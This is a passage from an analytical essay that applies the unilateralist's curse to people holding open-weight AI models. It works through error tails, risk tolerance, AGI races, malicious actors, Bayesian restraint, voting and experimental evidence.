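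This result assumes that holders make new errors each month. If the same people judge the same evidence in the same way every month, they will reach the same answer, and the chance stays at 15% however many months pass. Real holders probably fall between these two cases. Their judgements will change more when new people download the model, or when a new release makes the step easier or seems to make it safer. Some of the new evidence will also be good, which should make everybody's errors smaller. Twelve months are therefore unlikely to carry as much risk as twelve independent rounds, but they carry more than one round.

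### How wrong is the most mistaken holder?

The most important unknown is how often people make very large errors (the tail of the error distribution). In a normal distribution, an error above 4 standard deviations is 43 times rarer than one above 3, and an error above 5 is another 110 times rarer. Real errors may not become rarer this quickly as they get larger.

The next table compares four error distributions that have the same average and standard deviation and differ only in shape.

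| Distribution of errors | Even bet, 5 holders | Even bet, 5,000 holders | Chance at −4, 5,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no error above 1.73) | −1.28 | −1.73 | 0% |
| Normal | −1.13 | −3.64 | 15% |
| Laplace | −0.96 | −5.79 | over 99.9% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | −0.80 | −11.5 | over 99.9% |

In a Laplace distribution, large errors become only about four times rarer with each additional standard deviation. Student's t-distribution has even fatter tails, which get fatter as its degrees of freedom decrease.

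The choice of error distribution hardly matters with five holders, and fat-tailed distributions even look slightly safer because most of their errors are small. But a group of 5,000 will probably include someone whose error is far out in the tail, so the choice then matters a great deal. Majumdar and colleagues give the general rule that, for N holders, the largest error grows with the square root of ln N for normal errors, with ln N for exponential tails like Laplace's, and with a power of N for tails like those of Student's t.

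More holders need not mean more danger if there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be, as with the uniform distribution. Bostrom and colleagues prove in the notes to their 2013 paper that the chance of someone acting rises towards certainty as the group grows, unless such a limit exists and the step's harm is greater than the largest possible error. Some steps may be so plainly terrible that no sincere person could think them beneficial. For those steps, adding well-meaning holders does not increase the danger, which comes from people who want the harm.

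Nobody seems to have measured the tail for judgements about dangerous AI research. The nearest large body of evidence comes from science. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, it divided the difference by the reported uncertainty.

If the errors were normally distributed, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times that uncertainty. The actual share was about 2% in medicine and 12% in studies where separate laboratories measured the same thing without knowing each other's results. Student's t-distributions with roughly two or three degrees of freedom fitted the data far better than a normal distribution.

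A lone holder's errors are unlikely to have thinner tails than those of the scientists in Bailey's study. The scientists had instruments, earlier results and colleagues to check them, and a lone holder may have none of these. The comparison is limited, though, because measuring a radioactive half-life is very different from judging whether to publish a dangerous method, and Bailey's results partly reflect scientists' overconfidence in their own precision.

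A few careless people are enough to produce a fat tail. Suppose that 4,950 of the 5,000 holders make normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 50 make errors with a standard deviation of 3. The careless holders are no more optimistic on average than the rest, but the chance that somebody takes a step at −4 rises from 15% to 99%, and one of the 50 is almost always responsible.

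The number of holders and the correlation between their errors matter less than the shape of the error distribution. With normal errors and 5,000 independent holders, the even bet is at −3.64. It moves to −2.99 with 500 holders and to −4.19 with 50,000. A correlation of 0.77 moves it to about −1.8, while replacing the normal distribution with Student's t moves it to −11.5. Counting holders more accurately would therefore help much less than finding out how badly the worst-informed few of them can misjudge a step.

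## What changes when holders differ in risk tolerance and aims?

In the previous section's formula, all holders want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, so anyone who takes a harmful step has misjudged it. Among the thousands of people who download a model, some will accept risks that others refuse, and some will benefit from a step that harms everyone else.

### Adding a personal threshold

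Suppose each holder has a personal threshold, t, and acts when their estimate of the step's value is above it. A naive holder has a threshold of zero. A holder with a threshold of +2 acts only if they expect at least two units of good. One with a threshold of −2 will go ahead even if they expect nearly two units of harm. A holder therefore acts when:

error − t > −V*

Suppose also that thresholds are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are independent of each other and of the errors. The variances then add up to 2, so the combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The chance that at least one of N holders acts becomes:

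P = 1 − F(−V*/√2)^N

Varied thresholds have the same effect as making everyone's errors 41% larger, even though nobody's judgement is worse and the average holder is no more reckless.

| True value V* | 5 holders, all thresholds zero | 5 holders, varied thresholds | 5,000 holders, all thresholds zero | 5,000 holders, varied thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11% | 34% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
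| −3 | 0.7% | 8% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.016% | 1.2% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| −5 | 0.00014% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 64% |
| Even bet at | −1.13 | −1.60 | −3.64 | −5.14 |

When holders differ in risk tolerance and aims, the risk that at least one of five takes a step with a value of −3 rises about twelvefold. With 5,000 holders, someone would almost certainly take that step even if they didn't differ, so the increase shows up for steps with values of −4 and −5.

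Differing thresholds also change who acts. When one of the 5,000 takes a step whose true value is −5, they have typically overestimated its value by about 2.7, so they think it is about −2.3. They expect the step to do harm but take it anyway because their threshold is about −2.7.

If every holder learns the step's true value, the errors disappear but the thresholds still vary. Because the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, the results are the same as in the columns where all thresholds are zero. At a true value of −3, there is still a 99.9% chance that at least one of 5,000 holders acts.

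The standard deviation of 1 for thresholds is an assumption. If it were 0.5, the even bet for 5,000 holders would be at −4.1, and if it were 2, at −8.1. Thresholds and errors may also be related, since people who are comfortable with risk may see less of it. A correlation of 0.5 between optimism and risk tolerance would move the even bet from −5.1 to −6.3. Measuring the spread in thresholds would require a survey of what chance of catastrophe people would accept for a stated benefit. Asking how likely they think a catastrophe is would only measure differences in their estimates.

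A holder may have a low threshold for acting because they tolerate more risk or because they stand to gain personally. These two causes call for different remedies, and both differ from making a mistake or wanting to do harm.

### Mistaken judgement

Sharing information works well against mistakes. If five holders with independent errors average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.45. For a step whose true value is −1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead falls from 58% to 1.3%.

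Bostrom and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't share information before deciding, because the decision is whether to disclose it. For example, a holder who has found a dangerous method can't send the details to 4,999 others to ask whether publishing it would be safe.

Sharing also does not correct a mistake that everyone makes. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Pooling the designers' estimates would not have helped, because they all relied on the same wrong assumption.

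### Greater tolerance of risk

Two holders can agree that a step has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 99% chance of speeding up medical research, and still disagree about whether to take it. More evidence won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts.

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) models disagreement over aims with the same example Bostrom and colleagues use, countries that can each cool the planet cheaply. In Weitzman's model, the countries make no mistakes but want different amounts of cooling. Since no country can easily undo another's cooling, the one that wants the most, which Weitzman calls the "free driver", decides for all of them.

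Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. If each is free to act, the planet gets 10, and four of the five countries get far more than they wanted. Weitzman suggests treating each unit of excess cooling as three times as bad as a unit too little, which makes 1 the best level for the group. He proves that, under these assumptions, the group reaches the best level if any increase needs three-quarters of the votes and any decrease needs only a quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2.

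*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that found the overcooling Weitzman's model predicts. When players could counteract each other's cooling, they suffered heavy losses, partly because of the way they competed. This is a reason not to rely on careful holders to undo what a reckless one has done, although defending against an AI-enabled attack need not become this kind of contest.

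The remedy for differences in risk tolerance is a collective decision about how much risk is acceptable, and it has to bind the people who lose the vote. Weitzman calls the proposal naive because there are few precedents for binding votes even among countries. Thousands of anonymous holders would be harder to bind. A vote on whether to publish the weights would involve far fewer parties.

### Private gain at other people's expense

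Some holders will judge a step correctly and dislike the risk as much as anybody, but take the step because they get the benefit and other people suffer most of the harm. A researcher might gain a reputation by publishing a dangerous finding first, or a small company might attract investors by releasing a model with an ability that no other open model has.

The gain doesn't have to be large. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the population. Making people twice as altruistic, so that tempting them took 2%, would prevent the disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

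Some public goods, such as a new vaccine, take only a single effort to provide. The economist Scott Barrett argues that somebody will probably provide such a good if the country that benefits most would gain more than the whole cost (in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues*, 2006). The same reasoning applies to a harmful step if we count only the costs to the person taking it. Posting a file costs almost nothing, so even a small private gain is enough.

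Telling this holder more about the harm to others won't change their decision unless they care about that harm. If they don't, they need a reason of their own to avoid it, such as having to pay for it. Making them pay works only if somebody can identify them and they have enough money.

#### Why one exception is enough

Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other cases. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts. If each household in a town maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how well the whole town is protected.

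In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) notes that the world can slow climate change without Monaco's help but can't eradicate polio unless every country takes part. Keeping a dangerous method secret is like eradicating polio, because 4,999 silent holders cannot make up for one who publishes.

Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for a low contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments, with the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot ones.

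Holders of open-weight models have a reason to hold back only if they expect everyone else to do so, and that becomes unlikely in a large group. If each holder is 99.9% likely to hold back, and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them do is 99.5% for five holders and 0.7% for 5,000. Holders also don't know how much caution is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that groups failed to reach the required level of contributions more often when people didn't know what it was, especially for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome.

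Barrett has a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries provide by not doing something. Examples in the table from his book, reproduced in AI Impacts (2016), include not using or testing nuclear weapons. Mutual restraint needs no funding, but it is hard to enforce, and the main tools are treaties, norms and customary law. AI Impacts suggests that governments able to build superintelligent AI might develop a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

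The nuclear taboo has had to hold among only nine nuclear-armed states, and each can retaliate against the others. Barrett's 2006 chapter explains why agreements are harder to enforce among more countries. A threat of punishment must be severe enough to deter cheating, but it must also be credible, meaning that the punishers would be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. The United States and Canada can each threaten to resume polluting the Great Lakes if the other does. As more countries join an agreement, the rest lose more by abandoning it to punish one cheat, so the threat becomes less credible. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the other countries went ahead without it.

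Holders of open-weight models can't use this kind of threat, because if one of them publishes a dangerous method, the others gain nothing by publishing more. Any punishment has to come from outside the group.

Treating restraint as a public good also assumes that everyone wants it. Anomaly criticises Barrett for sometimes confusing what people want with what a moral theory says they should want. Many open-source developers regard holding back research as a harm, and calling restraint a public good won't persuade them.

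#### Races

Competition can make even a step that threatens everyone privately worthwhile. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

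follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, and I is the cost of deploying. π is the chance that the AI is safe, and D is the harm each competitor suffers if it isn't.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the leader takes all of it. Deployment costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 100. The leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower to lose 20, so each would rather deploy first, even at a loss. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the expected losses would be 194 and 200. Leading would still be better by 6, because the expected cost of catastrophe is the same for both.

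Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss is 1,000. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger without making either side more willing to wait.

The result depends on comparing leading only with following. If neither competitor deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 14 or 20. Tan justifies leaving this option out by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if given the chance. Tan reports that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the competitors decide beforehand whether to race, and both can stay out if the expected loss from catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether each side can still believe that the other will wait.

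Bostrom imagines a version of this problem in the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, the project's scientists checked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it wouldn't. If they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

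##### A different use of the name

Tan also considers competitors who each believe their own AI is safer than their rival's. The more such a competitor fears catastrophe, the more willing it is to deploy first. Suppose it thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's only 75%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the smallest prize for which it would deploy first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss is 200, it would deploy first for no prize at all, to stop the rival from doing so.

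Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but it differs from the effect Bostrom and colleagues described. In their model, a holder who thinks a step is more harmful is less likely to take it, and the most optimistic holder acts. In Tan's model, the most worried competitor has the strongest reason to act. Convincing everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought makes action less likely in the original model and more likely in Tan's. Better evidence about whose AI is safer would help reduce Tan's effect, since two competitors can't both be right that their own is safer.

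Tan proposes two remedies for the race itself. One is to make a developer liable for the harm its AI causes, so that the leader has more to lose from a catastrophe than the follower does. Tan argues that liability could deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because developers can't know in advance whether a failure will be small or total. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower 40% of it would be enough to eliminate the suicide region.

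These remedies apply to the leading companies and perhaps the few dozen other organisations that could train a competitive model. Most holders aren't in such a race, although researchers do compete to publish first.

### Intent to harm

Bostrom calls the small number of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

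If a share q of holders want to cause the harm and are able to, the chance that at least one of N holders acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If one person in a million has such motives, the chance that at least one holder does is 0.5% among 5,000 holders and over 99% among five million. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 39% among 5,000 holders. Nobody knows the true rate among people who download AI models, and many people with such motives would lack the skill to act on them. Lack of skill matters less when the model is more capable.

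This formula doesn't include the step's true value. In the unilateralist's curse, the more harmful a step is, the less likely anyone is to want to take it, but a person who wants to do harm may prefer a more harmful step. In a note, Bostrom reserves the name "unilateralist's curse" for people who share goals but disagree in their judgements. When someone is malicious, sharing information may even increase the harm, because it can show them which method would do the most damage.

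Bostrom argues that deterrence can't solve the problem either, since some of these people would act even if they were certain to be caught. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. A technology might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and if a single attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, the group would have to shrink to zero to prevent it.

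The remaining option is to stop the attempt or make it fail. Bostrom suggests practical measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers instead of selling them the machines. These measures work when an attacker needs something that is hard to get. For attacks that require only common materials, he describes surveillance of the entire population, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones. He acknowledges the risk of totalitarianism and doesn't claim that such a system would be worth having. He also leaves open whether a technology this dangerous will ever exist.

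### Who becomes a holder?

An AI company chooses whom to hire, limits which staff can use its strongest models, and can dismiss people who break its rules. Its board, investors and regulators can object to its plans. Someone who downloads a model's weights faces none of these checks.

In the threshold model, even modest screening could matter. With 5,000 holders and a step at −5, the chance that somebody acts is 64%. Excluding everyone with a threshold below −2, about one holder in 44, would lower it to 16%, whereas excluding half of the holders at random would lower it only to 40%. Real screening would be less effective because an interviewer can't observe anyone's threshold directly.

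Bostrom thinks screening is most useful soon after a dangerous technology appears, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Checking applicants for those jobs more closely would then give people time to develop other protections. Publishing the weights of a model that can do the specialists' work shortens or removes this early period.

Companies don't necessarily select for caution, though. People who think that building powerful AI is too dangerous are less likely to found an AI company or apply to one. Tan observes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified joining the race by arguing that they would handle AI more responsibly than their rivals. Bostrom and colleagues notice the same problem with holding a vote among those able to take a step, since it can exclude people who never developed the means only because they decided long ago that the step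 was a bad idea.

If this selection lowered the average threshold at five labs by one unit, the chance that at least one lab would take a step with a value of −3 would rise from 8% to 34%. A 34% chance would be a serious risk, but with 5,000 unscreened holders, someone would almost certainly take the same step.

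## Would careful holders hold back?

The naive holders in the previous sections act on their own estimates without asking why nobody else has acted. If the holders share a goal, this is a reasoning mistake that each could in principle correct without talking to the others.

Suppose a holder has found a method that they think would do more good than harm if published, and that thousands of others could have found it too. The holder's decision matters only if nobody else publishes the method. But if the others have considered publishing it and chosen not to, most of them probably think that publishing is harmful, and the holder has no special reason to trust their own judgement over everyone else's. Before publishing, the holder should therefore ask how good the decision would look if they were the only one in favour of it.

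Economists advise bidders to use bid shading. A rational bidder for an oil field works out what the field would be worth if their own estimate were the highest, and bids that amount, which is lower than their original estimate. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to the unilateralist's curse, and recommend that each holder estimate the step's value as if they were the most optimistic person in the group.

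### How much more cautious?

The 2016 paper works out the best threshold for a group whose members all use the same one. It assumes that the true values of possible steps and the holders' errors both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. In a group of two, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1.

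The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five holders and 3.7 for 5,000. With naive holders, there was an even chance that someone would take a step whose true value was −1.13 for five holders or −3.64 for 5,000. The higher thresholds almost exactly cancel this bias, so the step with an even chance of being taken is now one that does neither good nor harm.

If all 5,000 holders used this threshold, the chance that somebody takes a step at −1 would fall from over 99.9% to 0.8%. A good step at +0.5 would still go ahead 98% of the time, because at least one of so many holders would almost certainly overestimate it by enough to pass the threshold. On these assumptions, careful reasoning nearly eliminates the curse, even if the holders never communicate.

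### When the evidence is only a yes or a no

The result is much less encouraging when each holder's evidence is cruder. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person sees either a green light, meaning that the step is good, or a red one. The light is right 75% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out a model of this kind in full. Its mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must reach a unanimous verdict.

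In the post's example, taken from the 2016 paper, vaccine researchers have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish. Before anyone sees a signal, publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and a harmful publication is exactly as bad as a missed good one. The researchers all want the best outcome, and their signals are independent.

Suppose five researchers each plan to publish if they get a good signal. When one of them gets a good signal, their choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which under the plan means that all four got bad signals. The good signal cancels one bad signal, leaving three, and each of those triples the odds that publishing is harmful. The odds of harm are then 27 to 1, so the researcher should stay silent. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium in the game theory sense, because anyone who expects the others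 to follow it has a reason not to.

Never publishing isn't an equilibrium either. If the other four would stay silent whatever they saw, their silence isn't evidence. The researcher then has only their own signal, which is right 75% of the time, and should publish.

#### Acting some of the time

The solution lies between the two plans. Holders with a bad signal never act, and holders with a good signal act with some probability a. When a is small, most people stay silent even if they have had good signals, so each person's silence is only weak evidence of harm. In equilibrium, the silence of all the others together exactly cancels one good signal, and a holder with a good signal is indifferent between acting and waiting. For signals that are 75% accurate and a group of N holders:

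k = 3^(1 ÷ (N − 1))

a = (k − 1) ÷ (0.75k − 0.25)

Here k is the factor by which one silent holder raises the odds of harm. With 15 holders, k is 1.08, and fourteen silent holders raise the odds by a factor of 1.08^14, or about 3, which is just enough to cancel the good signal. Each holder with a good signal then acts about 15% of the time.

| Holders | How often a holder with a good signal acts | Chance somebody takes a harmful step | Chance nobody takes a good step | Chance of a harmful step if all are naive |
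|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 42% | 19% | over 99.9% |

With 5,000 holders, each acts so rarely that on average only 0.55 of them act if the step is harmful and 1.65 if it is good. Adding more holders hardly changes these averages, because each holder becomes proportionally more cautious. The chance that at least one holder takes a harmful step therefore levels off near 42%.

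That is far better than the near certainty with naive holders, but it is still poor. Without communication, the 5,000 holders make the wrong choice 31% of the time on average, despite having 5,000 pieces of evidence between them. Any one of them, deciding alone for everybody with one piece of evidence, would be wrong 25% of the time.

The growing chance of missing a good step matches a result Feddersen and Pesendorfer found for juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others must have good evidence of guilt and vote with them. A larger jury can then be more likely to convict an innocent person. Holding back from a step also requires unanimity, because any one person can take it.

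The results depend heavily on the stakes. If the harm from a bad step is twice the loss from missing a good one, the chance of a harmful step among 5,000 holders falls to 18%, but they miss 54% of the good ones. If the harm is three times the loss, a signal that is 75% accurate never justifies acting, so nobody acts. More accurate signals reduce both kinds of mistake. With 90% accuracy and equal stakes, the chance of a harmful step is 24% and the chance of missing a good one is 8%.

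### How strong can one holder's evidence be?

Careful holders almost eliminate the problem in the first model but still take 42% of harmful steps in the second, because the models differ in how strong one person's evidence can be.

When each holder sees only a green or red light, nobody can have better than 3-to-1 evidence that a step is good. No holder can be singled out as better informed, so the group has to rely on a few people acting more or less at random. In the bell-curve model, estimates can be any size. If a step is good, at least one of 5,000 people will probably have an estimate high enough to outweigh the evidence from everyone else's inaction, and a high threshold leaves the decision to that person.

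Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, similarly changed the jury model by letting jurors' evidence vary continuously. Jurors then no longer need to randomise, and each votes to convict if the evidence of guilt is stronger than a cutoff. This makes the equilibrium more plausible, since people rarely decide at random whether to publish a paper. Duggan and Martinelli first concluded that large unanimous juries always keep some chance of error, but later found that the errors can disappear if there is no limit to how strong one juror's evidence can be.

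A holder who gives a dangerous AI method a very high estimate may have seen something others missed, or may have blundered. If errors follow a bell curve, insight is the likelier explanation because large errors are so rare. Blunders are much more common if errors have the fat tails that Bailey found in scientific measurements. If errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 5,000 holders use the threshold of 3.7 that would be best for a bell curve, there is still a 97% chance that one of them takes a step whose true value is −3. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on how often holders make very large errors, which nobody has measured.

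### Ten naive holders

Both models also assume that everybody reasons carefully. Suppose that ten of the 5,000 holders are naive and act whenever they get a good signal. If the step is harmful, the chance that all ten get a bad signal and hold back is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so the chance that at least one of them takes the step is 94.4%. The other 4,990 holders can't lower that chance, even by never acting. Three naive holders would be enough to make it more likely than not that someone takes a harmful step.

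The outlook is less bleak in the bell-curve model, where the group behaves roughly as if only its naive members existed. The chance that at least one of ten naive holders takes a step is 82% at −1, 21% at −2 and 1.3% at −3. If all 5,000 holders were naive, the chance at −3 would be 99.9%. Persuading most holders to be careful could therefore prevent the worst mistakes even if a few ignored the argument, but it would do little to prevent milder harm. It also would not stop people who understand the argument but accept more risk, or people who want to cause harm.

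#### One exception costs nothing

A holder who follows the argument might still wonder whether they personally have to hold back. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) studied people with identical goals and equally good evidence who can't communicate. He proved that if they all use the best strategy that everyone could share, nobody can improve the expected outcome by switching alone. But if that strategy involves randomising, as it does with 75% signals, switching alone doesn't worsen the expected outcome either.

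Suppose one of the 5,000 careful holders starts acting on every good signal. The chance of a harmful step rises from 42% to 57%, while the chance of missing a good one falls from 19% to 5%. If both mistakes are equally bad, these changes cancel out, so the holder could truthfully argue that their exception does no damage on average. But if ten holders act on the same argument, the chance of a harmful step rises to 97%, and the group's average rate of mistakes rises from 31% to 48%. No individual has an incentive to keep to the equilibrium, and it fails when a handful of people stop doing so.

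*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extended Armstrong's kind of result to a wider range of teams, including AI systems that share the same learned parameters. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If each taxi tosses a coin, both go to the same place half the time. Neither taxi can do better by changing its strategy alone, but both groups would always get a ride if the taxis had agreed on roles beforehand. The paper proved that, in a broad class of games, a team whose strategy relies on randomising can always improve it by having several members change together in different ways.

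Holders could choose one person to decide for all of them. In the 75% model, this lowers the average rate of mistakes from 31% to 25%. A developer could also train a model so that agents running on it all follow one cautious policy without having to discuss it. But holders of an open-weight model can retrain it, and only a few would need to do so to undermine the shared policy.

### What a careful holder needs to know

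To choose the right threshold, a holder has to know roughly how many others there are. Suppose 5,000 holders with 75% signals each believe there are only 2,500. They will act about twice as often as they should, and the chance of a harmful step rises from 42% to 67%. If they believe there are 500, it rises to 99.6%. If they believe there are 50,000, it falls to 5%, but they miss 85% of the good steps. Underestimating matters less in the bell-curve model, where believing there are 500 holders raises the chance of a step at −1 from 0.8% to about 15%.

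Errors of this size are likely with open-weight models. The number of people with a copy, the number able to take a particular step and the number who have thought of it could easily differ by factors of ten. The last number matters most here, because silence is evidence of harm only if the silent people have considered the step and rejected it. Most people who download a model have probably never considered most of what they could do with it. A holder with a new idea may be right to conclude that nobody else has had it, but a holder who has missed an obvious danger can reach the same conclusion.

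The others may also be silent for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a lack of time or fear of their employer. And if they all read the same safety evaluation, their silence may be little more evidence than one person's opinion. In notes to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real people have different starting beliefs, share information and don't know how many others there are. They write that including all this in the equations is possible but would make the model far more complex, and conclude that the method is usually infeasible for humans, who only roughly approximate perfect reasoners. Experiments can test how closely people follow it in practice.

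The argument also fails when it matters who takes the step. A holder can ignore the cases in which somebody else acts, but only if its own choice wouldn't change the result in those cases. In Tan's race between two AI developers, each thinks the other's system is less safe, so going first seems most valuable when the rival is about to act. A developer in that position has no reason to assume that its rival will hold back.

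### Voting instead of guessing

Holders who can communicate do much better than holders who have to infer each other's views from silence. The next table compares different ways for five holders to decide in the bell-curve model.

| How five holders decide | Chance of taking a harmful step at −1 | Chance of missing a good step at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
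| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The person chosen in advance can be anyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, that it could be the tallest member of the group.

The advantage of voting grows with the size of the group. If each person's signal is right 75% of the time, a majority vote among five people is wrong 10% of the time, and a vote among fifteen only 1.7%. Fifteen careful holders who can't talk to each other are wrong about 30% of the time on average. The 5,000 wouldn't all have to vote, since a random fifteen would be enough. If the holders share a goal, the vote might not have to be binding. Duggan and Martinelli point out that when each juror has only a yes-or-no signal, one show of hands reveals everything the jury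 knows, after which the jurors should all want the same verdict.

The fifteen would need to find each other, though, and nobody could safely tell them the details of a dangerous method. The other 4,985 would also have to accept the result. A vote protects against naive holders no better than private restraint does, since ten people who ignore it and act on their own good signals still have a 94% chance of taking a harmful step. Even if such a norm would work once accepted, thousands of strangers might not accept it.

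### Does anyone need to be this careful?

Armstrong's 2016 reply suggests that people often don't need to reason like this, because institutions serve the same purpose. A single city could probably afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries have learned to settle such matters through long negotiations, in which they share information and compare estimates. He adds that courts, markets and academia often make good use of people who are biased or wrong.

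Without such institutions, people have to supply the caution themselves. Armstrong gives the example of the inventor who put lead in petrol in the 1920s. Governments had no effective way of noticing or regulating the pollution, so the inventor should have been much more careful than usual. Armstrong's more recent example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The researchers answered their critics with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those methods suit ordinary laboratory work, but Armstrong sees no reason to expect them to cope with a small chance of a catastrophe.

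By this standard, how much a holder should hold back depends on what happens after they act. Someone who proposes a new safety technique has little reason to raise their threshold for acting, because they can expect others to test the technique before anyone relies on it. Someone about to post a dangerous method has more reason to hold back, because there is no later check on that decision.

Armstrong also argued that large technology companies need to worry about the curse more than small ones. A large company can give a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, while regulators can more easily stop a small company's product later. Open-weight models weaken that distinction, because one person with no customers can post a file that regulators would find as hard to withdraw as anything a large company released.

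## Do people and AI agents hold back in experiments?

When one person can decide for a group, people usually hold back too little. The main evidence is from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Others were economic games that members of the public played for money. The people who could impose an outcome all had the same goal but different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

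The researchers' real-life example is the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other scientists might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk, but the genome became public because one team went ahead.

Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than not acting, even if others may know more. But they also dislike being the only one to blame for a bad outcome, so they sometimes don't act even when acting looks worthwhile. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. Fear of blame reduces the problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

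That exception fits a handful of AI labs better than thousands of people who hold models. Someone who can post a file anonymously also has less reason to fear blame. The people tested included AI researchers, but the conclusion covers all the groups together, so it isn't evidence that AI researchers are more or less careful than doctors or judges.

### The two-box game

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation in 2025, using figures from Lewis and colleagues' data. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The whole group opens box A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case they all open B. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance of being right, from 51% to 100%. Players decide beforehand how reliable a hint for B must be for them to choose B.

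A player who acted on any hint would set this threshold at 51%. In Baldava's reconstruction, people set it at about 76% on average in groups of three and 77% in groups of 50 when the prize was one cent. A $1 prize raised it by 4.4 points.

The best threshold is about 74% for three players (Baldava's approximate formula gives 75%) and about 97% for 50. The threshold rises with the number of players because the silence of 49 people is much stronger evidence against B than the silence of two. The size of the prize doesn't affect the best threshold, because the group loses the same amount whichever box it wrongly opens.

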